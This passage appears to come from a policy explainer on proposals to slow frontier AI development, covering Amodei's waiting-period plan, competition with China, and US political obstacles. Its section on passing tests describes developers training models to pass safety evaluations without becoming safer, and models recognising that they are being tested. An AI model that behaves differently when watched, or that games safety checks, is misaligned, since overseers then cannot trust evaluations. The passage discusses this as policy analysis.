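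Le Pogam also objects that Amodei would give officials the power to stop AI development without explaining how to keep those officials trustworthy. A government could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Amodei's defined procedure would help prevent this, and courts could review the decisions. Lifland still expects disputed judgements because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but he would rather trust the government to make them than the companies, which profit from going ahead.

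### Losing ground to China

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If his waiting period delayed automated AI research by two months and China didn't slow down, a six-month lead would shrink to four. A five-month delay to AI that can do most office work would shrink it to one. By his figures, American developers could therefore stay ahead after a short wait, but not after a delay of several years unless China slowed down too.

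Amodei opposes a complete pause partly for this reason. He would rather protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and supports three bills in Congress that aim to do so.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he believes an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants American companies to stop AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious. If negotiations failed, the companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause would be a large gamble, because China could use it to catch up and then refuse to negotiate.

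Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei worries that an authoritarian government might agree to slow down and then cheat. IFP suggests using existing talks between the US and Chinese governments to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance.

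### Passing tests without being safe

When two months are worth $4 billion, a developer has a strong reason to pass the test by any means available. It could train a model on examples very similar to the test questions until the model passed, without making it much safer in other situations. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested, and Pachocki expects models to get better at this.

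Written assessments have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic couldn't manipulate if it wanted to. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

Testers can make cheating harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. Chen and colleagues used secrecy on a small scale when they hid a test from their research agents. Evaluators inside the company can also look for signs that a developer trained its model to pass the tests. But a developer can't fully prove that a model is safe while the science of testing is so immature. Lifland therefore prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, rather than let them proceed whenever they appear to have met a safety standard.

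A limit on computing power or a fixed wait is harder to cheat than a safety test because nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. For the same reason, it rewards safety research less. Legislators could combine the two approaches by making every developer wait at least 60 days, and longer if its model failed the safety tests. Developers would then save money by solving problems early, and evaluators would still have at least 60 days to discover whether a developer had merely learned to pass the tests.

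### The White House's refusal

In September 2026, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. He could veto a law like Amodei's, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. An agency that opposed slowing down might also rarely use its power to extend a wait.

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

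Developers could agree to adopt Pachocki's limits without a new law, as far as antitrust rules allow. The theoretical work on pacing suggests such an agreement would last only if each company could see what the others were doing and had enough to lose from a race. Google has given little sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

States can act without the president's approval unless Congress stops them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Courts can already hear negligence cases against developers, and a state legislature could adopt strict liability or require insurance for companies that do business in the state.
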